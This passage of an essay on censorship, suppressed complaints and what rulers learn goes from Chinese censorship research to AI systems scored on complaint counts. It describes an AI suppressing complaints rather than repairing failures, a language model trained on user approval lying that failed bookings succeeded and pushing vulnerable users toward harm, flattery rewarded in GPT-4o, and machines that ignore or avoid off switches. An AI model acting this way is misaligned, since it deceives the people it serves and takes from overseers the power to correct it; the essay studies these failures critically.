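3. Some communities do badly, partly because of corrupt officials and partly because of national conditions that nobody can observe directly.
4. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly until they reach the limit, and the government punishes the officials concerned.
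5. Each community that is doing badly decides whether to revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed if more communities join.

In a hypothetical country with 100 counties, 10 are in trouble in a good year, 40 in a middling year and 80 in a terrible year, and each kind of year is equally likely. A county in trouble will revolt only if it expects at least 70 counties to join. With a free press, everyone would read about all 80 troubled counties in a terrible year, and all 80 would revolt.

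Now suppose the government blocks every report after the fortieth. People who read about 40 troubled counties cannot tell a middling year from a terrible one. Those who live in a troubled county should think a terrible year twice as likely as a middling one, because their own county is twice as likely to be in trouble in a terrible year. They therefore expect about 67 counties to join a revolt, which is not enough, so they stay at home. The government cannot allow even one more report, because a forty-first would reveal that the year is terrible.

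A complete ban would also prevent a revolt in this example, but officials could then steal without fearing exposure. With a limit of 40, journalists expose every troubled county in good and middling years and half of them in terrible ones. This gives the government most of the benefit of a free press in keeping its officials honest. But the government also punishes some officials who were only unlucky, and has to pay all officials more to compensate for that risk.

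The limit also restricts what the government can learn. In a terrible year, it learns of only 40 of 80 troubled counties and cannot identify the officials responsible for the rest. Lorentzen points out that a government censoring this way does not know the true level of discontent. It therefore knows least about its failures when it has the most. In practice, a government has other sources, which the model leaves out to isolate the effect of the press.

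A ruler may also be unable to use honest news to reassure people. Suppose citizens already believe most of the country is in trouble and will revolt if they hear nothing. The ruler would be better off with a free press, because good news would then keep them from revolting. But they know he would be tempted to suppress bad news whenever it appeared, so they don't believe the good news. In the model, he can credibly promise to allow some reporting only if he uses the reports to discipline his officials.

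### China's experience with partial censorship

Much of what happened in China in the 1990s and 2000s fits Lorentzen's model. In 1994 state television began a prime-time programme called *Focus* that investigated corrupt local officials. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* reported that whole villages in Henan had caught HIV by selling blood to businesses that often profited local officials. In 2007 a television journalist revealed that as many as 1,000 people, including children, were working as slaves in Shanxi's brick kilns.

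The Party's propaganda department often let journalists investigate such a scandal before telling them to stop. It did so after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, when reporters were asking whether corruption explained why so many schools had collapsed. An editor told Lorentzen that the authorities stopped coverage because articles about an incident tended eventually to turn to its causes. The producers of one investigative programme reportedly had instructions to keep negative reports below a certain share.

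These cases are consistent with a deliberate policy, but the evidence comes largely from news reports and interviews. Officials might also have reacted late and clumsily to a series of embarrassments, which would look much the same from outside. Lorentzen's published paper, *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), argues that a regime adjusts how much reporting it allows to the level of social tension. An extension of the paper's model implies that the spread of news the regime cannot control, for example through the internet, may lead it to restrict newspapers further.

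Journalists have since lost some of that freedom. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes how the authorities clamped down on economic journalism and even arrested people for reporting bad economic news. State-owned enterprises and large private companies also press the state to censor damaging stories, or pay media companies to drop them. A ruler who has given censors power over the news can thus lose information for reasons unrelated to his own safety.

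### What the censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts that criticized the government, even savagely, were no more likely to disappear than others. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together outside the government's control, and deleted them whether they attacked or praised the government.

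In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, the three researchers opened accounts on many Chinese sites and posted texts they had written themselves. They varied the content at random, which let them separate the effect of criticism from that of collective action, and they reached the same conclusion as before.

If this is right, China's leaders can learn which policies people dislike while making it harder for them to organize. Deleting a post hides it from other citizens, but the censor has already read it. In Lorentzen's model, by contrast, journalists who have reached the limit stop reporting and the government learns nothing more. China's leaders lose information later, when people who have seen posts vanish or the police visit those who wrote them decide not to write, and neither study could count what went unwritten.

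Later research found more suppression of criticism. In Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018), about 60 people who worked in the Chinese media predicted how censors would treat different kinds of content. They said censors would usually tolerate complaints that the government was failing to provide public services and block challenges to the Party's leading role. They thought censors would be far more likely to censor content that combined the two. The sample is small and the answers are only predictions, but they suggest that people can report a collapsed school as long as they do not blame one-party rule for it.

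Talgatova lists other studies, in China and elsewhere, in which censors removed criticism that did not call for action. The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky raised a different objection to the original study. Some of the criticism that survived was about policies the government had asked the public to comment on, so its survival did not show that censors would tolerate uninvited criticism.

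A ruler also has less control over the line between permitted and forbidden criticism than the models assume. Talgatova describes how website operators, advertisers and media owners remove material in advance because the rules are vague and they fear trouble. In Russia, for example, private media firms disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-government messages or calls to mobilize, even without explicit orders. Each firm has reason to be stricter than the government wants, because letting through too much will hurt it far more than removing too much.

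These limits on criticism weaken some kinds of correction more than others. A ruler who permits complaints about local officials but not about his own policy can discover that a county governor is stealing grain, but he is much less likely to hear that his grain quota is starving the county. Lorentzen quotes an instruction to Chinese journalists to "swat flies but don't beat tigers". Mao made a similar distinction during the famine, when he praised a report that blamed deaths on officials in Yunnan but purged his defence minister for blaming the Great Leap Forward.

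### Complaints that officials keep from their superiors

Even complaints that the ruler wants to hear may not reach him. *Concealing Corruption* (2018), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, compares complaints that Chinese citizens posted online with a monitoring agency's internal reports to higher officials. The agency systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage, though it seldom deleted the posts or falsified anything.

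The original complaints were public, but senior officials responsible for millions of people read summaries, so whoever writes the summary largely decides what they learn. If an agency passes on 90 of 100 complaints about potholes but only 20 of 100 about bribery, its superiors will think people complain about potholes more than four times as often as bribery. Asking citizens to complain more would not help, because doubling both kinds of complaint would leave their proportions in the summary the same.

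Central censors worry mostly about news that could endanger the regime, but provincial propaganda offices also try to hide local failures that could damage their officials' careers. In Lorentzen's model, the central government wants to read about such failures. Pan and Chen studied only one agency's reports, so they cannot establish how common this concealment is. But Chinese officials had the same reason to exaggerate harvests in 1958, long before the internet.

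A ruler can get information without relying on his subordinates by letting citizens complain in public, where journalists and rival officials will also see the complaints. But other discontented citizens will see them too, which is what he wanted to avoid.

### Information and pressure

People who voice complaints tell those in power what is wrong and give them a reason to act, because ignoring a complaint could lead to unrest, a lost election or an angry superior. A ruler would often like the information without the pressure, and private petitions, complaint hotlines and confidential surveys seem to provide that. China's state news agency, Xinhua, has long written confidential bulletins for leaders about matters that newspapers may not print.

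Officials can be informed and still lack a sufficient reason to act. Regulators in the pollution experiment already had the emissions data, but they responded much more strongly to public complaints than to private ones. East Germany's leaders had the Stasi's reports on why people were unhappy and ignored them.

A private channel can work well for a ruler who wants to solve the problem. If he is annoyed that rural clinics have no medicine, he can read confidential letters, find out where the medicine went and dismiss the thieves. The channel is much less useful when the ruler benefits from the failure or caused it himself, because nobody else knows what he has read or can blame him for doing nothing.

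A ruler who ignores complaints may stop receiving the information in them, because people complain partly in the hope of a result. Suppose an office confiscates a farmer's field. Getting it back is worth 20 days' work to him, and writing a petition takes one day, so he will write if he thinks the chance of success is better than one in 20. If the office used to grant one petition in five and now grants one in 50, he will probably stop writing once he and his neighbours notice. The office then receives fewer petitions although it is still taking fields. It has suppressed the farmer's complaints by ignoring them, without anyone threatening him.

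Complaints may decline slowly, because some people find it satisfying to speak and others keep hoping. The workers who stayed in their jobs after answering a survey had no reason to think it would raise their pay, since their employer would never see it. A ruler could therefore keep collecting complaints for years without acting on many of them, and might even calm people by asking. But he would miss some information that he can get only when people put pressure on him. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, a dictator tests how far he can raise water charges, and he learns the limit from the same protests that threaten him. He could not easily learn it from private letters, because writing one takes little effort and does not commit the author to doing anything more.

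### The safety valve and the official dissenter

Near the end of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman warned that managers have a short-run interest in keeping their freedom to act, so they will try to turn feedback into a "safety valve" that lets members complain without changing anything. His example was a democratic government, that of the United States during the Vietnam War.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed sending more troops to Vietnam early on. In October 1964, when about 23,000 American military personnel were there, he wrote a long memorandum questioning the assumptions behind the policy, and he later urged President Lyndon Johnson to cut his losses. Johnson did not silence him. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia in the White House, described in 1968 how Ball's colleagues made him their official devil's advocate. They would ask him to make his case, he would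 feel he had done his duty, and they would feel they had considered the alternative and continue the escalation. Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Hirschman thought a dissenter in this position loses influence because his colleagues know in advance what he will say and can discount it. To keep his place in the discussion, he also has to behave as a member of the team and give up the threat to resign in protest, which might have forced Johnson to answer him. Hirschman complained that American officials had almost stopped using that threat.

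Ball's case can also support a less cynical view of tolerated dissent. *Going to War in Vietnam* (American Diplomacy, 2007) says his opposition went through phases and was sometimes inconsistent, so his colleagues may not always have known what he would say. It also argues that officials who opposed their president's foreign policy helped define the options he considered. Without Ball, the administration might have considered withdrawal even less.

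But Johnson's main difficulty was not a lack of information. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser, in a telephone call he recorded, that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for but did not think the United States could get out. He feared the political consequences of losing a country to communism, and Ball's private memoranda did not make escalation any riskier for him at home. Ball left the government without a public protest in September 1966, when about 300,000 American soldiers were in Vietnam.

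## What happens when a governing system is scored on how little people complain

President Johnson feared what voters would do if he followed George Ball's advice. A governing optimizer has no election to lose, so how it deals with complaints depends largely on the score its designers choose. The number of complaints is a tempting choice, because offices already record it and nearly everyone would like it to fall. The case against it has five premises:

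1. The system's score improves when it receives fewer complaints.
2. The number of complaints is the number of failures multiplied by the reporting rate, if we leave unfounded complaints aside.
3. The system can lower the reporting rate, and this is sometimes cheaper than repairing failures.
4. The system learns about failures mainly from the same complaints.
5. It does not fully correct for its own effect on the reporting rate.

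If the first three premises are true, the system will sometimes suppress voice instead of repairing failures. If the last two are also true, its model of citizens' interests will get worse, especially where it has suppressed the most voice. The first premise describes a design choice and the second is arithmetic, so the dispute is about the other three.

### Repair or deterrence

Suppose a city has 1,000 failures, residents report 60 per cent of them, and its governing system has a budget of 1,000 units. The system can spend 5 units to repair a failure, or 10 units to lower the reporting rate by half a percentage point, for example by adding questions to the complaint form.

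| | Failures | Reporting rate | Complaints | Failures inferred by a system that assumes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system acts | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 1,000 |
| It spends everything on repair | 800 | 60% | 480 | 800 |
| It spends everything on deterrence | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 167 |

Deterrence prevents 500 complaints, while repair prevents only 120. If the system uses deterrence but still assumes that people report 60 per cent of failures, it divides the remaining 100 complaints by 0.6 and infers that there are 167 failures. If the council then told it to repair everything, it would set aside 835 units for a job that takes 5,000.

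No mixture of repair and deterrence reduces complaints more than deterrence alone. A unit spent on repair removes a fifth of a failure, and so 0.12 complaints. A unit spent on deterrence lowers the reporting rate by 0.05 percentage points, which removes half a complaint when there are 1,000 failures. Repair would be the better investment only if the city had fewer than 240 failures, so the temptation to suppress complaints is greatest in the worst-run cities. The temptation also grows as the reporting rate falls, because repair then removes fewer complaints. At a reporting rate of 10 per cent, a unit spent on repair removes only 0.02.

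These prices are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If lowering the reporting rate by half a point took 50 units instead of 10, the system would score better by spending its money on repairs. Extra questions on a form cost little, but serious intimidation requires people to carry it out, and residents may respond by protesting or going to the newspapers. So the third premise is true of only some cities and some kinds of complaint.

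Uneven suppression distorts the system's model more than the totals suggest. Suppose the 1,000 failures are split equally between two districts, and the system makes complaining harder in only the first, where the reporting rate falls to 10 per cent. The system receives 50 complaints from the first district and 300 from the second. Assuming a reporting rate of 60 per cent in both, it infers 83 failures in the first and 500 in the second, and sends most of its repair crews to the second.

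The system can end up suppressing complaints without any plan to silence people. It might try a small change to the complaints website every week and keep the changes that are followed by fewer complaints. Some changes would reduce complaints by answering residents' questions, and others by wearing residents out. The system would keep both kinds because both improve its score.

### Language models trained on users' approval

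A language model can learn to hide failures in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the users gave replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

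In one set of conversations, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it discouraged the user from travelling, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The bookings still failed, but fewer users expressed displeasure. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had been safety-trained and the method relied only on random variation among replies.

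In other conversations the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to identify them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A governing system might similarly learn which claimants give up after one refusal and refuse only those. A council that checked the average treatment of claimants would hardly notice.

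Williams and colleagues had trouble correcting the behaviour. When they mixed examples of safe conduct into the training, the model did better on safety tests but behaved only slightly better with users. When they used another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the results were somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

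The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such strategies when users reward them, but not how often real people do.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained publicly that it flattered them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that the company found the model could also reinforce users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had rewarded the flattery. If the public complaints had also counted against the model in training, it might have learned to discourage them.

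### Correcting for silence

A more capable system might still estimate failures correctly when complaints fall. If it has data showing that the reporting rate is now 10 per cent, it can divide 100 complaints by 0.1 to get 1,000 failures. It could measure its own effect on reporting by experiment, for example by introducing a longer form on a randomly chosen half of the city's streets. Both halves should have about the same number of failures, so if residents send 50 complaints from the streets with the long form and 300 from the others, the form has cut reporting to about a sixth of its former level.

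This comparison gives the ratio between the two reporting rates but not the rates themselves. The system needs other evidence, such as an inspection of randomly chosen streets, to show that people initially reported 60 per cent of failures. It has to repeat the exercise as people's willingness to complain changes. It also has to treat each kind of failure separately, because a form that hardly deters reports of potholes may deter most reports of bribery.

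Small mistakes about the reporting rate also matter more when few people complain. If the true rate is two points below the system's estimate, the system will underestimate the number of failures by about 3 per cent when the estimated rate is 60 per cent, and by 20 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Like the benefits office, the system cannot identify which failures went unreported, and there are now 900 of those instead of 400.

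A system scored on how little people complain has little reason to look for failures that nobody reports. Repairing a failure that nobody would ever have reported doesn't reduce complaints, so by that measure an inspection that uncovers one wastes money. Inspectors who knock on doors may even remind residents that they can complain. The system's one use for inspections is to estimate how many failures there are, which it must know roughly to decide whether repairing them or deterring complaints is cheaper, and therefore how much to suppress complaints.

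A capable enough system might therefore model residents' interests accurately and neglect them anyway. The fifth premise would then be false, and suppression would not damage the system's model, but residents would be no better off. The councillors might still be misled, because they would see complaints fall from 600 to 100 but not the system's internal estimate.

### A system that is unsure what people want

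The system would have a reason to protect voice if its designers told it to serve residents' interests but left it uncertain what those interests were, because it could use complaints to find out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by examining free evidence before choosing, and expects to gain if the evidence might change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper, anticipated Good's work.

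If U(a) is the value of an action a, and e is the evidence, the theorem says:

E[maxₐ E(U(a) | e)] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best action after seeing the evidence, and on the right she picks the action that looks best without it. The left side cannot be smaller, because after seeing the evidence she can still pick the action she would have picked without it.

Suppose a system is considering closing the counters at the benefits office and moving all applications online. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that this would benefit residents by 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it would harm them by 20. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is slightly better than doing nothing. If complaints during a trial would reveal whether the change was harmful, the system could go ahead only in the good case, for an expected value of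 0.7 × 10 = 7. The complaints are therefore worth 6, and suppressing them would work against the system's own aim.

The theorem assumes the evidence is free. If running the trial and reading the complaints took the equivalent of 8, the system would do better without them. Good also assumed that the decision-maker becomes certain of the evidence and updates by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that the evidence was true. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a complaint that a clerk may have misheard.

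What the system values matters most. If it is scored on the number of complaints, each complaint provides evidence but lowers the score as soon as it arrives.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot with an off switch. The robot can disable the switch and act, propose the action and wait for a person's response, or switch itself off. The person knows how much the action is worth to her, and switches the robot off if the action would harm her. With the numbers from the benefits office, acting at once is worth 1, waiting is worth 7 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot gains 6 by waiting instead of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person decides rationally, the expected value of waiting is never lower than that of the other two options, and is higher whenever the robot is unsure whether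 the action would help or harm her.

The gain from waiting can disappear if people make mistakes. If residents misjudge one measure in five, good or bad, waiting is still worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4 to the system that is 70 per cent sure of its plan, which is more than it gets by acting at once. But if it is 99 per cent sure, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting about 7.9, so it overrides the residents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. A governing optimizer could treat adults the same way if it were confident enough.

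A governing system that mistakes silence for satisfaction can become overconfident when it suppresses dissent. Each complaint it deters makes it more certain that its measures are good, so it expects to learn less from the complaints that remain. A system that understood why people were silent would avoid this mistake and have reason to make complaining safer and easier.

Even such a system is limited in what it can learn from people's behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines how an AI system infers a person's goal from an action that would be best under either of two goals. If every action that is best under her actual goal is also best under the other, the system cannot become certain of her goal from seeing her take one of them, however rationally she chooses. It learns something only if more actions would be best under the other goal. The system therefore learns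 nothing from silence if silence is the only sensible choice for both satisfied and frightened claimants.

### Mistakes the system does not suspect

A system can be uncertain about many things and still be certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show why this matters. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are from her behaviour. In Carey's games, the machine has a one-in-ten chance of containing a programming error it does not suspect.

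In the first game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. She recommends an action, and a machine without the error takes her advice into account. The error reverses a sign, so the faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever she says. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain in the others.

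An off switch does not help the person if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine calculates that carrying on is worth more than stopping, so it ignores the order. Carey found that the person could come out ahead if the designers forced the machine to obey. The person could then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine disregarded the recommendation, scoring 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth. But if the machine could avoid the situations in which the switch worked, it did so, and the losses returned.

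Two attempts to fix this with extra rewards also failed. When Carey gave the machine a large reward for shutting down, it shut down even when it had no fault. When he compensated it for whatever it would lose by shutting down, it still avoided the switch if doing so brought even a trivial benefit.

A council would face similar difficulties if it required its system to investigate every complaint it received. If the system treated complaints as harmful, it would still have an incentive to stop them from arriving. If the council instead rewarded the system for receiving complaints, the system could improve its score by provoking them.

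Scoring a system on complaints builds in a mistake of the same kind, even if the programmers make no error. The system's calculations may allow for uncertainty about which measures reduce complaints, but not about whether fewer complaints are better. Now that this danger is well known, its designers could add uncertainty about that assumption. Carey objects more broadly that they would have to do the same for everything that might matter, including mistakes nobody has thought of, and that reasoning about so many possibilities is computationally intractable.

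His probabilities and payoffs are made up, so the games show how correction can fail but not how often it would. *The Off-Switch Game* remains sound for a machine whose assumptions are right, but an off switch is most useful when those assumptions are wrong.

A system might also lose the concepts it needs to interpret a complaint. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that systems that can modify themselves to improve a narrow score may discard distinctions that contribute nothing to the score but are needed to represent fairness, consent or harm. Corrections that involve those concepts would then look like noise or isolated exceptions. For example, a system that recorded only the type and location of each fault could not record a claimant's objection that a clerk had humiliated her. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have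 confirmed it in systems already in use.

### Complaints as evidence

Designers could keep complaints out of the score. The system would aim to serve residents' interests and use complaints only to estimate how well it was doing. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined whether this distinction is enough to protect a machine from misleading feedback. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward.

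A robot that pursues the reward its sensor reports will stay in the shower if the water makes the sensor read high. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a robot that pursues the true reward and treats the sensor reading as evidence does equally badly. If the sensor might be wrong in n situations, either robot can lose a share of 1 − 1/n of the available reward, even if the sensor is actually wrong in only two of them. With ten such situations, the loss is 90 per cent.

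The second robot fails because it can learn about a situation only by being in it. While it stands in the shower, its sensor gives the shower an excellent reading, and no reading taken elsewhere contradicts this. A governing optimizer that intimidates residents would have the same problem if it could learn about the intimidation only from the residents it intimidates.

The worst case isn't necessarily typical, because the result depends on what the system expects before it starts. A system that began by suspecting silence would do better in a frightened city but worse in a contented one, where it would waste money looking for failures that did not exist. Everitt and colleagues also proved that if any reading might be wrong in any way, no strategy can guarantee less than half the loss of the worst strategy. Designers therefore have to know something about how their evidence can be wrong.

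Designers can make the problem much easier by letting the system learn about each situation from several others. Everitt and colleagues showed that the system can discover the true reward if it can observe each situation from another that is known to be reliable. If none is known to be reliable, it needs more than twice as many viewpoints as could be wrong. When at most one could be wrong, three are enough, because at least two will be right and agree. A city might ask current residents, former residents and visiting inspectors about the same policy. But if two of the three groups keep quiet because they fear the mayor, the majority will be wrong.

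Everitt and colleagues also considered having the system choose at random among good options instead of always taking the one that looks best. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 possible measures by how few complaints it predicts, and five of the top 100 work by deterring people from complaining. If deterrence reduces complaints most, a system that always takes the top measure will choose a deterrent. One that picks at random from the top 100 will do so only 5 per cent of the time. It will also usually miss the best measure that doesn't rely on deterrence, and the method fails if most of the top 100 are deterrents.

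Complaints can also affect the score indirectly. If the formula for residents' interests just divides the number of complaints by 0.6, the system can still improve its score by deterring people from complaining. To avoid this, the system has to judge each change by its likely effect on failures, using its best current understanding of why people complain. A longer complaint form would then not improve its score, since all 1,000 failures would remain. The council could still undo this safeguard by renewing contracts only with suppliers whose systems produced few complaints, because suppliers would then have a reason to build systems that deter complaints.

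Using complaints only as evidence removes the direct reward for silencing people, but it does not give the system a way to recognize silence that has other causes. The system also needs independent evidence and a goal that gives it a reason to seek that evidence.

### Beijing's hotline

Since 2019 Beijing has used complaints to score local officials. Residents report problems by calling 12345 or using an app, and the city passes each case to one of 333 township and subdistrict governments. Zhang, Zhai and Li (2023), in *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness*, describe how the city scores these governments. Every month, staff telephone randomly chosen people who have complained and ask whether the government responded and solved the problem, and whether they were satisfied. The score is the average of the percentages who answer yes to each of the three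 questions, and the city publishes a monthly ranking.

Software helps to assign the cases in Beijing, but the officials are human, so Beijing is evidence about the effects of a score and not about how an AI system would respond to one. The score also measures how well officials handle complaints rather than how many they receive, so a local government can receive twice as many complaints without lowering its score if it handles them equally well.

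The Beijing Municipal Government claims that the share of problems solved has risen from 53 to 94 per cent since the system began, and satisfaction from 65 to 95 per cent. According to its *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025), the hotline handled 24.195 million cases in 2024, 12.9 per cent more than the year before. The growth suggests that officials have not discouraged callers on a large scale. But the total does not measure failures, because it also includes inquiries, suggestions and requests for help, as the government's *Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2026) explains.

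*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) is based on interviews with 42 officials and hotline staff and more than 60 hours observing their work. Before the reform, a resident called repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain, and nobody came until her complaint spread on social media. Officials said it had been safest to prove that a problem was someone else's job. Under the new system, the software assigns a case to every office that has to act, and they all lose marks if it remains unsolved. The average resolution time fell from over 20 days to under five by the end of 2022.

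Some officials also began looking for problems before anyone complained. One district inspected air-conditioner drains in June so that the hotline would receive fewer calls in July. These officials reduced complaints by removing the cause. Wanting fewer complaints therefore does not always lead to suppression, at least when officials can fix the problem themselves and their superiors can see whether they have.

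Zhang and colleagues followed all 333 local governments from February 2019 to December 2020. Low-ranked governments tended to improve their score the next month, while high-ranked ones tended to slip. The effect was weaker where one district supervised many local governments. The researchers interpret the pattern as officials working harder after a bad result and relaxing after a good one. Chance may also explain part of it, since an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, although the researchers report that their result held up in several checks.

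The score still gives officials a reason to discourage complaints they cannot solve. Suppose 100 people have complaints and a local government can solve 90 of them. If it persuades eight of the other ten people not to call, its resolution rate rises from 90 per cent to 98 per cent (90 out of 92). The follow-up calls would not reveal this, because the city telephones only people who have complained. Neither study measured how often officials discourage complaints in this way.

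Li and colleagues also expect officials to favour quick fixes that close a case within the seven-day deadline but leave its cause in place. They base this on theory and research into other programmes, and did not count such cases in Beijing. They had unusual access because the authorities invited them to observe the reform. Wenzhao Li co-wrote both studies, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

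The pandemic exposed another weakness of the system. In autumn 2022, callers flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care. Local officials could not solve these problems because they had no power to change the policies that caused them.

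## Whether surveillance and prediction can replace complaint

While large numbers of people were calling Beijing's hotline in the autumn of 2022, the Chinese government was also tracking them through their phones. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. A government that can follow people's movements, read their messages and film their streets may seem to have little need for their complaints. If it can work out what people want from this data, silencing them would do little damage to its model of their interests.

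Surveillance can plainly replace complaint for some failures. In the town where residents reported only 15 per cent of 1,000 broken streetlights, a sensor on every lamp post would detect all of them, however busy or frightened the residents were. China's largest factories already have emissions sensors, and the regulators who ignored violations there had the data but were under too little pressure to act. It is more doubtful that surveillance and prediction can replace complaint for failures that no instrument records, such as a clerk's threats, or for finding out what people think of a policy.

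The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a much broader claim in 2018. According to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), Harari argued that authoritarian governments would collect vast amounts of data on what people say and do, then use machine learning (software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases) to work out what people want and manipulate it. He thought that the desire to concentrate all information in one place, which had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, might become their "decisive advantage".

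His claim holds only if behaviour reveals what people need, fear distorts the data less than it distorts complaints, and officials pass on what they find. Most of the dispute has been about the last two conditions.

### Data that officials and software distort

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, took the opposite view from Harari. According to Farrell's later summary, it argued that authoritarian governments struggle to produce good data because officials falsify any figure that affects their careers. Machine learning cannot solve this political problem, since a model trained on false figures will make false predictions. It can also add self-perpetuating errors of its own, and a dictatorship has few critics who are free to point them out.

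An error can perpetuate itself when a prediction determines where officials look for evidence. Suppose two districts each contain 100 people with a serious grievance, and the government has 100 informers, each of whom can discover one grievance a year. Last year's records happened to show 60 grievances in the first district and 40 in the second, so the software sends 60 informers to the first and 40 to the second. They find 60 grievances in the first and 40 in the second, as predicted. The software will repeat this allocation every year, although both districts have the same number of grievances. Residents of the second district could correct the error by complaining only if complaining is safe.

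Farrell conceded that the essay made claims about what was plausible, and that nobody should stake their life on them. A central government can also use machines to check on its own officials. Satellite images would probably have exposed the harvest claims of 1958, because no official in Shandong could have altered the images. The argument about falsified figures is strongest for data that local officials collect themselves, and applies less to data from sensors they cannot tamper with.

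### What software learns from frightened people

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested how repression affects software that censors posts. He argues that people who fear punishment reveal less of what they think, so software trained on their posts has less to learn from and performs worse. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In an earlier abstract he called it the "digital dictator's dilemma", echoing Wintrobe's term. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces that abstract.

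Farrell describes how Yang went about it. He started with 10 million posts from Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which Farrell does not name. This allowed him to approximate the methods that real censors use. He reached four conclusions:

1. The software censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression.
2. Its accuracy falls further during political crises.
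3. Training it on more posts of the same kind improves it only negligibly.
4. Training it on Chinese-language posts about similar subjects from Twitter, which China's censors do not control, improves it significantly.

All four make sense if the software can recognize only what it has seen. Suppose Weibo users once criticized a leader by a rude nickname, but stopped after the police arrested some of them. A new model trained on later Weibo posts will not learn the nickname, even from ten times as many posts, because none of them contain it. Twitter users may have been using it all along, but the model was not trained on their posts. When a crisis makes people on Weibo angry enough to use the nickname again, the model will miss it.

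In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026), a democratic activist and former legislator from Hong Kong, is more doubtful about the value of foreign data. He says that people in China write in puns and coded phrases that may not resemble anything on Western platforms. He also reports that in academic simulations, adding outside data did not make up for the political bias in the original data. This and Yang's finding can both be true if foreign posts repair only some of the damage. Chinese platforms still employ human censors for ambiguous posts, who can act quickly once they know what to look for. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" spread on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed them, and one user found that WeChat had blocked even a private joke about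 immortality.

Yang assumes that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis, which may be too simple. Lu, Pan and Xu (2020) analysed over five million Weibo posts from the early days of the COVID-19 pandemic, between December 2019 and February 2020. Criticism of the Chinese government surged when it locked down Wuhan, when controversies arose over medical supplies, and when Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the virus, died of it. But support for the government surged at nearly the same times. A crisis can therefore increase both the criticism and the support that people express, and may also change what they think.

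Yang's study measures how well software censors, not how well a government understands citizens' interests. A program could flag every post about a collapsed school without recording which school or who had built it. When the program misses a critical post, officials can still read it, so poor censorship may leave them better informed. The study matters here because software that estimates discontent from people's posts would have the same shortage of examples. Yang's experiment was not designed to measure how much information about citizens' interests would be lost as a result.

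### False alarms and missed threats

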